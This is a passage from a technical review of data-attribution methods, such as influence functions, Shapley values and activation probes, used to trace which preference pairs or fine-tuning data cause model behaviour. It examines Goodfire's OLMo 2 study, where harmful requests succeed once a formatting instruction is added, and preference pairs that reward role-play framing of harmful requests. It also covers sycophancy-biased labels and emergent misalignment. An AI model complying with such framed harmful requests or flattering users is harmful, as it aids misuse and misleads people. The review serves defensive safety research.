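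The comparison with older methods is somewhat uneven because *MAGIC* tests predictions for a single training run, while EK-FAC and TRAK estimate average effects over runs. Some of their apparent error is variation between runs, which they weren't designed to predict.

That variation may be very large. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings correlated at no more than 0.09. Scores that described one run almost perfectly were therefore almost useless for predicting which blocks would matter in the next. Averaging over seeds should recover whatever the runs have in common, but even with a correlation of 0.09, the averaged scores would need about 40 runs to correlate at 0.9 with the common part. Each run would also need MAGIC's backward calculation.

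Groups of examples gave steadier results. Worked arithmetic examples and bare arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. Lee and colleagues then deleted each of the four kinds of arithmetic data in turn and trained for eight epochs. Deleting the kinds with more extreme scores did more damage, and the order matched the prediction exactly, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion. The size of the influence was informative here even though its sign varied from block to block. The worked examples also shared the test's format, which may explain some of their importance.

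### The case against influence functions

Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones and fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on them. They then checked whether the training example with the highest influence on each harmful answer from the resulting models was one of the 20.

For Llama 2 7B, it was harmful 0.1% of the time with a plain gradient product, and 0.3% and 7.3% of the time with two approximations that include curvature. Comparing the model's internal representations gave 97.7%. On Mistral 7B, the three gradient-based methods scored between 10% and 21%, and comparing representations scored 96%.

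Random guessing would be right 8% of the time, so the two lowest figures for Llama need an explanation, and gradient size is a plausible one. If a few harmless examples had very large gradients, they could come first for almost every query in an unnormalised ranking. LESS uses cosines to prevent a similar problem with short answers.

Representations also succeeded only partly. Their 20 top-ranked examples included 51% of the harmful data for Llama and 16% for Mistral. The mixture contained no refusals of similar requests, so a method could succeed just by recognising a dangerous topic. In DATE-LM, including such refusals made representations much less reliable.

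Li and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning moved Llama's weights by a distance of 0.13 on both harmful and harmless data, but attack success was 91% after the harmful data and 0.5% after the harmless data. This is a weaker argument against influence functions than against gradient size, because influence functions multiply the parameter change by a target gradient, so they depend on the change's direction as well as its size.

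The result for Gemma suggests that poor approximations explain many of the failures. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results from a test in which they knew which sentences the model had learned each skill from. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical construction, such as "The boy hurt himself", and trained models with and without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with the sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong.

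For the largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right construction when it was "there are few…", but at most 30% did for words such as "himself". A keyword search scored 100% on "himself". For facts about the world, the best figure was 35%. Among the gradient-based methods, a version of EK-FAC without the final correction was the most consistent, and gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest.

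Many of the other highly ranked sentences were less directly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn to write "himself" after "the boy". According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested this indirect support by deleting the most influential sentences that lacked the construction. This reduced accuracy more than a random deletion of equal size.

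Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same size so that large ones would not dominate. This removed one effect of text length but introduced a bias toward very short texts. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." often ranked highly for facts, because a single name supplies most of the gradient of such a short text.

### A retraining test on preference pairs

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) tested the use of curvature in influence estimates on preference data. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, estimated each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, deleted the pairs with the worst scores and retrained the model. The preference judgements concern the quality of summaries, not values.

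Deleting the worst 10% of pairs raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the data. The gain wasn't statistically significant, and accuracy measured on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Deleting the pairs ranked worst by plain gradient similarity did about as well as deleting random pairs.

Gradient similarity was better than curvature-based influence at finding the helpful pairs. When the researchers deleted the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful, the reward model did no better than chance. When they deleted the same number using curvature-based influence, accuracy was still about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters for detecting harmful pairs but not helpful ones.

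Their comparison of the rankings makes that explanation doubtful, because the two methods agreed strongly about which pairs were worst but hardly at all about which were best. If both methods deleted mostly the same harmful pairs, the difference between their results is probably noise. The collapse after deleting helpful pairs is much larger and harder to dismiss as noise. It is good evidence that gradient direction can identify preference pairs that a reward model needs, at least on this dataset. The researchers had also removed the original posts to save compute, so the model learned to score summaries without the text they summarised.

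Zhang, Wang and colleagues' DPO experiment points the same way, since selection by gradient products worked well there without any curvature.

### Assumptions that fail

The derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of the training loss, but developers stop training language models long before they reach one. DPO may not have a minimum, because its loss, −log σ(Δ), keeps falling as the margin Δ grows. If a model can satisfy every label, it can always lower the loss further by increasing the margins. Damping makes the calculation possible, but as Sindlinger and colleagues explain, it also changes what the score estimates.

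Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions predict the retraining of neural networks poorly. They interpret the score more modestly, as an estimate of how the trained model would respond to giving an example more weight while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their current values. They checked EK-FAC against that quantity, not against retraining. A pair that changed the course of training early on could have a large causal effect but a small score.

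The formula also assumes a small change in the examples' weights. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes that the linear estimate may not match the model's actual response once that change is no longer tiny. Even MAGIC, which computes the derivative exactly, predicts the effect of removing 1% of the data better than the effect of removing 20%. Deleting 30,000 of OLMo 2's 378,000 pairs, about 8%, would fall between those two cases.

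The estimated effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual scores. Xia and colleagues concede that two identical examples each get full credit, as if the model learned as much from the second copy as from the first. The same error would affect preference pairs that teach nearly the same thing.

### The target decides the ranking

An influence function ranks examples differently for each target behaviour, while a gradient norm gives the same ranking for all of them. The most obvious target for an influence function is often a poor choice.

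Coalson and colleagues wanted to find the text that makes a model toxic. They averaged the gradients of many toxic completions, used EK-FAC to rank the training data of a 160-million-parameter model, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model became markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

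Part of the problem was that documents scored highly for containing common words and punctuation, which make any English text more probable, including toxic text. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of harmless completions from the target. They also scored individual tokens, because one toxic line can have little effect on a long document's total score. Their full method reduced toxicity by as much as a factor of ten, but it penalises the selected tokens during training instead of deleting them, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of better ranking alone.

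An invented example shows how the same subtraction would work for refusals.

| Preference pair | Influence on refusals | Influence on compliant answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards clear prose | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rewards declining a harmful request | 2 | −1 | 3 |

When the target is refusals alone, the pair about prose ranks first. It makes refusals more probable only because it makes all well-written answers more probable. When the influence on compliant answers is subtracted, the relevant pair ranks first. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this kind of contrast was essential for two of their four grammatical constructions and made little difference for the other two.

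The choice of prompts for the target also matters. OLMo 2 refused plain harmful requests but often complied when they included a formatting instruction. If a model already gives a refusal a probability close to 1, the gradient of that refusal's loss is close to zero, and what remains may mostly reflect the refusal's wording. A target built from plain requests could therefore miss the pairs that caused the failure, even if the method estimated their influence on that target accurately.

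## What does Shapley-style attribution add, and has it been tested on preference data?

If a dataset contains two identical preference pairs, an influence function gives each full credit for what the model learns from them. The leave-one-out effect of each may be zero, because the other copy remains. The Shapley value divides the credit between them. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players in a cooperative game. Since 2019, researchers have applied it to machine learning by treating training examples as the players and a measure v of the trained model as the payoff.

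Suppose a developer adds the examples to the training set one at a time, in some order. Each example's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. An equivalent formula runs over the subsets S of the other N − 1 examples:

φ(d) = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {d}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before d.

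The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four of Shapley's axioms. Under these axioms, an example that never changes the outcome gets zero, and two examples that always contribute equally get equal values. The values of all the examples add up to the total change the data produce. If the outcome is a sum of several measures, such as scores on different prompts, an example's value is the sum of its values for each measure.

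### Two copies and a third pair

Suppose that training a model on pair A, its duplicate A′, or both raises a refusal score by 6 points, and that pair B always adds 2 points. Training on all three raises the score by 8 points.

| Pair | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| A′ | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 8 |

In three of the six possible orders, A comes before A′ and contributes 6 points. In the other three, A adds nothing because A′ has already supplied those points, so A's average is 3. The leave-one-out effects add up to only 2 of the 8 points.

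Preference datasets can contain thousands of pairs that have nearly the same effect on a model. Suppose that 3,000 near-identical refusal pairs together raise a model's refusal rate by 30 points, and that any 100 of them would have raised it as much. Deleting one pair changes nothing, so each pair's leave-one-out effect is zero. If no other data affect refusals, Shapley attribution splits the 30 points equally, giving each pair a value of 0.01 points.

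The individual values are still tiny, so a single unusual pair worth 0.02 points would rank above every one of the 3,000 refusals. Shapley values are therefore better for adding up the credit for a whole category of pairs than for finding the most important individual pairs.

### Too many subsets

Exact Shapley values require training a model on every subset of the data, and OLMo 2's 378,000 pairs have 2^378,000 subsets. Sampling random orders reduces the work, but even one order takes 378,000 training runs if the developer retrains after adding each pair. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) add in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that random variation between runs makes such values unstable. The values also describe an average over models trained on many subsets, not the model a developer plans to release.

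This average gives every subset size equal weight. A pair's effect when it joins ten others counts as much as its effect when it joins 377,990 others, although a developer with a full dataset cares mostly about the second. The Shapley value belongs to a family called semivalues, which weight subsets differently. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, regardless of size, and the leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the full dataset. Shapley values are the only semivalues that always add up to the total.

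### Adding up the steps of one run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues propose In-Run Data Shapley, which needs no retraining. It treats each parameter update as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the batch. The payoff for any subset of the batch is how much the loss on a validation example would have fallen if only that subset had supplied the update. The fourth axiom then allows the researchers to add up an example's values over all the updates in which it appears.

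Because each update is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the payoff well. To first order, the payoff is a sum of separate terms, one per example. Each example then contributes the same amount in every order, so no averaging is needed, and its value is

Σ η_t ⟨h_t, g_t⟩.

The sum runs over the steps t at which the example appears, g_t is its gradient, h_t is the validation gradient and η_t is the learning rate. This is the same score as TracIn, which adds up this gradient product over checkpoints, if every step counts as a checkpoint. To first order, the Shapley framework gives a new justification for the score but doesn't change it, and two copies of an example in one batch still each get full credit.

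The second-order version corrects for this by subtracting

(η_t²/2) g_tᵀ H_t G_t,

where H_t is the curvature of the validation loss and G_t is the sum of all the gradients in the batch. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the validation loss is ½(θ − 1)². Two identical examples each have a gradient of −1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Together they move θ to 1, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. The first-order formula gives each copy 0.5, twice the correct total. The correction subtracts 0.25 from each, and the remaining values add up to the actual fall of 0.5.

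The correction covers only examples in the same batch. With 128 pairs per batch, as in OLMo 2's preference stage, each of the 3,000 similar refusals would share a batch with only about one of the others. Redundancy across batches instead leads later refusals to receive less credit than earlier ones, because the validation gradient shrinks as the model learns to refuse. A single run uses only one ordering of the examples, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orderings.

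In-Run Data Shapley also does not account for how leaving out an early example would change the rest of training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates how removing an example from the step where it appeared would change the final model. By this measure, an earlier example has less effect when later examples teach the same thing.

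The two methods can therefore give more weight to different parts of a run. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, In-Run values shrank towards zero as training went on. Wang, Song and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model and found that estimated effects were high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end. Both experiments used ordinary text, but if preference training behaves similarly, a refusal's rank will depend partly on when it appeared in training.

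### What it costs and how well it works

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid computing a separate gradient for every example by extending Goodfellow's method from gradient norms to inner products, which only requires adding the validation example to each batch. Computing first-order values adds almost no training time, and computing second-order values roughly doubles it. The main drawback is that the developer has to choose the validation data before training starts, or save checkpoints and approximate the values later.

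The GPT-2 model had 124 million parameters and trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers and code. For random subsets of a batch, the first-order formula predicted the change in validation loss with a typical error below 10%, and the second-order formula below 4%. This shows that the approximation works for one step, but it doesn't show that the values predict the result of retraining.

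In another test, GPT-4 rewrote training passages, and each method had to find the original among about 320,000. For heavily rewritten passages, the original ranked 32nd on average with In-Run Data Shapley and 39th with an influence function. When the new text shared only a general topic with the original, the average rank was about 142 with In-Run Data Shapley and 292 with the influence function.

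Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested retraining on a subset of the Pile with about 10 billion tokens. They deleted every passage with a negative value, about 16% of the total under the second-order formula, and trained again. The new model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The first-order version did about as well, so the correction for redundancy made little practical difference. Filtering with an influence function helped slightly less, but that estimate used only the model's last layer. The comparison doesn't include a random deletion of the same size, and the test measured how well the model predicted ordinary text.

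The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, although the GPT-2 model was trained with a variant of Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training gradient with the update that Adam would make. The resulting values correlated at more than 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for the original version. Training with this method ran at 95% of normal speed.

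They also estimated Shapley values by retraining, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. But some of the disagreement may be noise between runs, and comparing two Adam runs would have shown how much.

Their retraining test includes random deletions. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify 5,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then deleted some of the sentences and retrained the model with three seeds.

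| Share deleted | Lowest values deleted | Random deletion | Highest values deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |

Accuracy follows the expected order in every row. But deleting the lowest-valued sentences beat random deletion by only 0.4 to 1.7 points, and with 872 test sentences, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

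### Credit for what?

Every version of In-Run Data Shapley multiplies by the validation gradient, so its values depend on the target, as influence functions do. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue that small, reasonable changes to the payoff can shift values substantially, and that people can exploit this to move credit between examples. For refusals, the payoff could be the refusal rate on plain harmful requests, the rate on requests with a formatting instruction, or the probability of a fixed set of refusals, and the axioms don't favour any of these.

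The fourth axiom does make it easier to compare targets. When the target is the difference between refusals and compliant answers, a pair's value is exactly its value for refusals minus its value for compliant answers. A developer who has calculated both therefore doesn't need another training run to get the difference, and the same is true of influence functions.

### Valuing nine sources of preference data

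*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to preference data, but it values whole sources rather than individual examples. It divides UltraFeedback into nine sources according to where the prompts came from. Four came from Flan, a collection of instruction data, and the others included ShareGPT, UltraChat and TruthfulQA. Training a model on every combination of sources would take 2⁹ − 1 = 511 runs, but the paper's method takes nine, one for each source.

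For any combination S, they rebuild the score of a response y from the base model π₀ and the single-source models πᵢ:

log π₀(y|x) + Σ [ log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ], summed over the sources i in S.

Suppose one source raises the log-probability of a refusal relative to a compliant answer by 1, and another lowers it by 0.4. The formula then predicts that training on both raises it by 0.6.

The prediction is exact if the model trains on one source at a time, uses each finished model as the reference for the next stage, and fully reaches a unique optimum at every stage. The loss depends only on how far the model moves from its reference, so a perfectly trained stage adds the same relative shift wherever it starts. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, and plain DPO may have no optimum. Tamine and colleagues mainly used IPO, a related method whose squared loss targets a fixed margin.

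Under these ideal conditions, training on a second, identical source would shift the model by the same amount again. But ordinary training on the two sources pooled would have the same optimum as training on one. The method may therefore misjudge redundancy, and accounting for redundancy is the main reason to use Shapley values.

Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on four models, from SmolLM with 135 million parameters to Phi-3.5-mini with 3.8 billion. They trained each model on combinations of three, six and nine sources, in three different orders, and measured how strongly it favoured the chosen response in 512 held-out pairs. The rebuilt scores differed from the real ones by at most twice the variation between seeds. DPO gave similar results on the two smallest models. The comparison doesn't show that the error is small relative to one source's contribution, which is what a Shapley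 value measures. The researchers also compared sequential training with ordinary pooled training on SmolLM, and the resulting models preferred different responses in only 1.3 to 3.0% of held-out pairs.

To calculate the values, they had the base model write 16 short responses to each prompt. They used each combination's rebuilt scores to pick one response, which three reward models then graded. For a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, sources that were valuable under one reward model tended to be valuable under the others. Most of the Flan sources had values close to zero, while ShareGPT and UltraChat stood out from the rest under one reward model. The sources kept their original sizes, so a high value may reflect the number of pairs in a source as well as their quality.

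The study didn't measure safety behaviour or test what happens when a developer drops the low-valued sources. Its design would also need to change to study refusals, because all the candidate responses come from the base model. If none of the 16 responses to a prompt is a refusal, a source that teaches refusal gets no credit on that prompt.

### Fair credit and what to remove

A fair division of credit doesn't necessarily show which data to remove. In the duplicates example, a developer who keeps the two pairs with the highest Shapley values keeps A and A′, which are worth 6 points together. Keeping A and B would give 8. A developer who relies on leave-one-out effects could make a different mistake, removing both A and A′ and losing 6 points.

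Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that this problem is general. Without an assumption about how the payoff depends on the data, no rule that uses only Shapley values can reliably do better than guessing at picking the more useful of two subsets. In their example, three data owners each have a Shapley value of 1/3. In one version, each holds a different third of the necessary data, so any two of them are worth 2/3. In the other, owners 1 and 2 hold the same two-thirds and owner 3 holds the rest, so owners 1 and 2 together are worth 2/3, but owners 1 and 3 together are worth the full amount.

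Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that Shapley values pick the best subset in two cases. In the first, the data divide into clean and bad examples, swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers the payoff, and the developer keeps as many examples as there are clean ones. In the second, each example has a fixed weight, and the payoff rises with the sum of the chosen examples' weights. Duplicates don't fit the second case. A and A′ are identical, so they need the same weight, but B would need a smaller weight than A because it is worth less alone, and a larger weight than A′ because it adds more to A.

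Their experiments with logistic regression, a simple classifier, agree with the theory. On clean data, selecting examples by Shapley value worked about as well as selecting them at random. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. Preference datasets contain both disputed labels and many similar pairs, so Shapley values might identify bad labels well but be a poor guide to which similar pairs to keep.

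The impossibility result also covers leave-one-out effects and Banzhaf values, so it isn't a reason to prefer either of them over Shapley values. Some questions are about credit. For example, a developer who wants to know how much of a rise in refusals came from one supplier's data needs shares that add up to the whole rise. But to decide whether to drop that supplier, the developer needs to test what happens when its data is removed.

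### Single pairs and safety

Searches for Shapley values on preference pairs, reward models or DPO turn up only the study by Tamine and colleagues. No published work appears to have calculated Shapley values for individual preference pairs, or to have retrained a model on data chosen by Shapley value and then measured refusals or other safety behaviour. Research on tracing harmful fine-tuning data uses other methods. For example, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients of a model's internal representations.

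Two experiments give some evidence for the first-order term, under a different name. Zhang, Wang and colleagues selected DPO pairs using gradient products, which are the In-Run term at a single checkpoint, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested a similar score on a reward model. Both retraining experiments measured quality rather than values, and neither included the interaction term, which would distinguish a Shapley value from an ordinary gradient product.

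## Which methods find the feedback behind a specific safety failure?

Goodfire ran the most direct test so far of whether attribution can find the preference pairs behind a safety failure. Most tests of attribution rely on bad data that the experimenters planted, but Goodfire studied a failure that nobody had intended. The researchers ranked OLMo 2's 378,000 preference pairs in three ways, changed the pairs at the top of each ranking, and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from its SFT checkpoint.

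The failure, described earlier, is that OLMo 2 complies with harmful requests after DPO if they include a formatting instruction. When a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor included "no more than 50 words", the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts and the SFT model in none. Goodfire first noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and took the 120 test prompts from that collection. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

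### Three rankings of the same pairs

Two of the methods, a probe and a version of LESS, need examples of the failure. To collect them, Goodfire had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. The researchers sampled 100 responses to every request from both the SFT and the DPO model, with and without the instructions, and GPT-5-mini scored the responses for harm. Only 150 requests showed the failure cleanly, meaning that the DPO model gave harmful responses with the instructions but none without them, and the SFT model gave none in either case.

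The probe is a direction in the SFT model's activations. For each of the 150 requests, the researchers ran the DPO model's response and the SFT model's response through the SFT model, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted the SFT average from the DPO average. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe b. They then treated every preference pair in the same way, subtracting the rejected response's average activation a(y⁻) from the chosen response's a(y⁺), and ranked the pairs by

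cos( b, a(y⁺) − a(y⁻) ).

A pair scores highly if its chosen response differs from its rejected one in the way that the DPO model's harmful responses differ from the SFT model's refusals. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses the score's sign. The pair that rewards the mocking poem scored 0.58, and the pair that rewards refusing to write insults scored −0.63, the lowest in the dataset.

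As a check, Goodfire added a multiple of the probe to the SFT model's activations during generation. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but its responses to plain harmful requests hardly changed. This shows that the direction can produce the failure, but not which pairs taught it to the model.

The LLM judge needs no examples of the failure. GPT-5-mini gave each response a toxicity score from 0 to 100, and Goodfire ranked the pairs by the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A second version also gave credit for following formatting instructions but did no better.

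The gradient-based method adapts LESS to DPO by comparing training gradients with a target gradient. Goodfire trained a small set of added parameters on a random 5% of the pairs for four epochs, then calculated the gradient of every pair's DPO loss at several checkpoints. The target gradient came from the same 150 requests, this time as preference pairs with the harmful response marked as chosen and a harmless one as rejected.

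### What retraining showed

Goodfire deleted the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs in each ranking and repeated DPO. It also deleted random pairs for comparison. Deleting the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%, more than the judge or LESS did. With only 3,000 deletions, however, the judge and LESS both did better than the probe.

One possible reason is that the probe averages over 150 requests, so the pairs closest to it may be very similar. Four of its top five pairs are requests for crude or sexually explicit comedy, and the fifth is the mocking poem. Deleting a few thousand similar pairs may change little while thousands more remain. Variation between training runs could also explain a small difference at that size.

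When Goodfire swapped the labels on the probe's top 30,000 pairs instead of deleting them, harmful responses fell by 78%. Like deletion, swapping worked better with the probe than with the other two rankings. Swapping also slightly lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, while deletion did not. Both methods made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Goodfire suggests that the pairs are systematically mislabelled, which is true if the label is supposed to mark the safer response. But the label marks the response that GPT-4o scored highest against a rubric, and a compliant response can score highest without any mistake in the scoring. Some of the top-ranked pairs are also matters of taste. For example, not everyone would want a model to refuse to write a bawdy story about Shrek.

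The largest reduction in harmful responses came from deleting all the pairs that involved certain source models. Twenty language models had written the responses in OLMo 2's preference data. For each ranking, Goodfire found the four models whose chosen responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, relative to how many chosen responses they had supplied. It then deleted every pair containing a response from any of the four. For the best set of four, this cut harmful responses by 84%, with no significant loss on GSM8K.

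This figure can't be compared directly with the 63%. If all twenty models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs (roughly 139,000, instead of 30,000) would include at least one of the four. The four models also differed between rankings, so it would be rash to blame particular ones. The best four came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity, which is some evidence that averaging the differences into one direction loses information.

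### The full cost of the probe

Ranking the data with the probe took about 12 H100-hours, or $30 at Goodfire's assumed price. LESS took 128 H100-hours, or $320, and the judge cost $500 in API fees. Goodfire therefore says the probe costs a tenth as much as the alternatives "once built", a comparison that excludes the cost of building it.

Building it required sampling 100 responses from each of two models to each of 8,000 requests, with and without instructions, and having GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million. The judge scored about 756,000 responses for $500. At that rate, scoring the 3.2 million would cost about $2,100, plus the compute to generate them. LESS used the same 150 requests, so this cost applies to it too, which makes the judge the cheapest method for a single investigation.

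The comparison changes if a developer already has examples of the failure, or can find enough of them with a smaller search. Once built, a probe can also score new preference data with very little compute. The judge, however, can rank the data before anyone knows about the formatting trick, because its instructions mention only toxicity.

### The same problem in newer data

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, looked for such failures before training. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. The researchers ran OLMo 3's preference data through a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had finished SFT. They grouped related features, sorted the preference pairs by the topics of their responses, and measured which features were more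 common in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

They then ran DPO and checked which features became more common in the model's own responses. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt accounted for 58%. Both tests took their prompts from the preference dataset and concerned groups of features, so they don't show how accurately the method can rank individual pairs.

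DPO weakened refusals, as predicted. The preference pairs that seemed responsible often put a harmful request inside a story. In one that Goodfire quotes, the user describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI and find someone who can supply a certain substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo, also describes how Goodfire traced part of the lost safety to such pairs. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes both responses in every pair.

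Bhalla and colleagues compared several remedies on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One was to filter out the suspect pairs. Another, called reward shaping, leaves the data alone and replaces the reward r during training with

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. Reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

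Their explanation is that filtering can only remove a lesson from the data, while a strong enough correction can teach the model the opposite. This may also be why swapping labels worked better than deleting pairs for OLMo 2, and it means the deletion result is better evidence about the cause.

### Biased labels in reward models

Earlier work had shown that ordinary preference data can damage behaviour that nobody was targeting. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using SFT followed by either reinforcement learning or DPO. After training, the models failed to recognise immoral actions 31% less often, but they agreed with stereotypes 150% more often, leaked private information 12% more often, and scored 25% lower on a test of common misconceptions. Toxicity hardly changed.

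These are relative changes, averaged over the models and both training methods. SFT caused most of the rise in stereotyping and most of the fall in truthfulness, while the preference stage, which trains on comparisons between responses, caused most of the privacy problem.

Li and colleagues then used influence functions to estimate how much each training example had contributed to each change. Their target was a pair of model responses, one from before a training stage and one from after. They reported an average contribution for each stage and treated high averages as support for the method. They took low or negative averages to mean that a few examples had caused most of the change, so almost no result could have counted against the method. The individual examples they inspected mostly matched their expectations, but they did not test the estimates by removing data and retraining.

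In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could find feedback labels they had deliberately changed. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and changed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a second set, they changed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each set.

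The target set for length bias was 2,629 validation pairs whose chosen response was shorter. For sycophancy, it was 171 pairs whose chosen response was less flattering. A training pair was treated as suspect if it was estimated to raise the loss on the target set.

The table reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered pair ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered one. Random ranking would score about 0.5.

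| Ranking | Length bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the target set | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low predicted probability of the chosen response | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the target set's activations (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest target activations | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The second row tests loss directly, because a reward model's loss on a pair rises as the probability it gives to the chosen response falls. On these data, ranking by loss was only slightly better than guessing, while ranking by influence on a suitable target was much better. None of the rankings used gradient norm.

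Even the influence ranking produces many false positives. To catch 80% of the labels altered for length, a developer would also have to flag about 34% of the unaltered ones. In a set of 15,000 pairs, the developer would flag about 5,500, of which about 790, or one in seven, had been altered. Some of the false positives may be labels that were already wrong in the original data. When Min and colleagues applied the length-bias target to Anthropic's unaltered data, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

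They also swapped the labels of the most suspect pairs and retrained. The changes below come from swapping 1.5 times as many labels as they had altered.

| Validation pairs | Before swapping | After swapping | Trained on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is shorter | 49.9% | 64.1% | 58.5% |
| Chosen response is longer | 44.9% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Chosen response is less sycophantic | 55.6% | 71.9% | 62.6% |
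| Chosen response is more sycophantic | 74.0% | 68.0% | 74.0% |

Accuracy rose on the pairs that the target set represented and fell on their opposites, so the method moved the reward model in the intended direction, and further than the original labels would have. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the developer trusts the target set. Min and colleagues did not report a comparison run with randomly swapped labels.

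The length result is also weak because the reward model did no better than guessing. Its overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, was about 47% before the swap and 49% after it. Training on the original labels also gave 49%. Either these models had learned very little about which responses people preferred, or the reported figures are wrong. The sycophancy models did better than chance, but their two validation sets are small.

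### Misconduct that spreads from narrow data

The next two studies use supervised fine-tuning to examine emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Attribution is hard here because the training examples look nothing like the behaviour they cause.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to estimate how much each training example strengthens a trait. An ordinary influence function takes its target gradient from the loss on a particular response, so it can favour training examples that share incidental words with that response. The paper's method instead uses the gradient of v·a, where a is the model's activation on a test prompt and v is an internal direction that represents the trait.

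They compared this with an ordinary influence function and two scores that need no gradients:

- Projection difference is v·(a_train − a_own), where a_train is the activation on the training answer and a_own is the activation on the answer the model would have written itself.
- The vector filter is simply v·a_train.

Kowal and colleagues derive both scores as approximations of their main method. The derivation ignores the curvature of the loss and the effect of a second matrix, which links changes on the training example to changes on the test prompt. Neither simplification is accurate in general, so support for the two scores depends on how well they work.

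On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 seconds, and each of the two gradient methods took nearly 20 minutes, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

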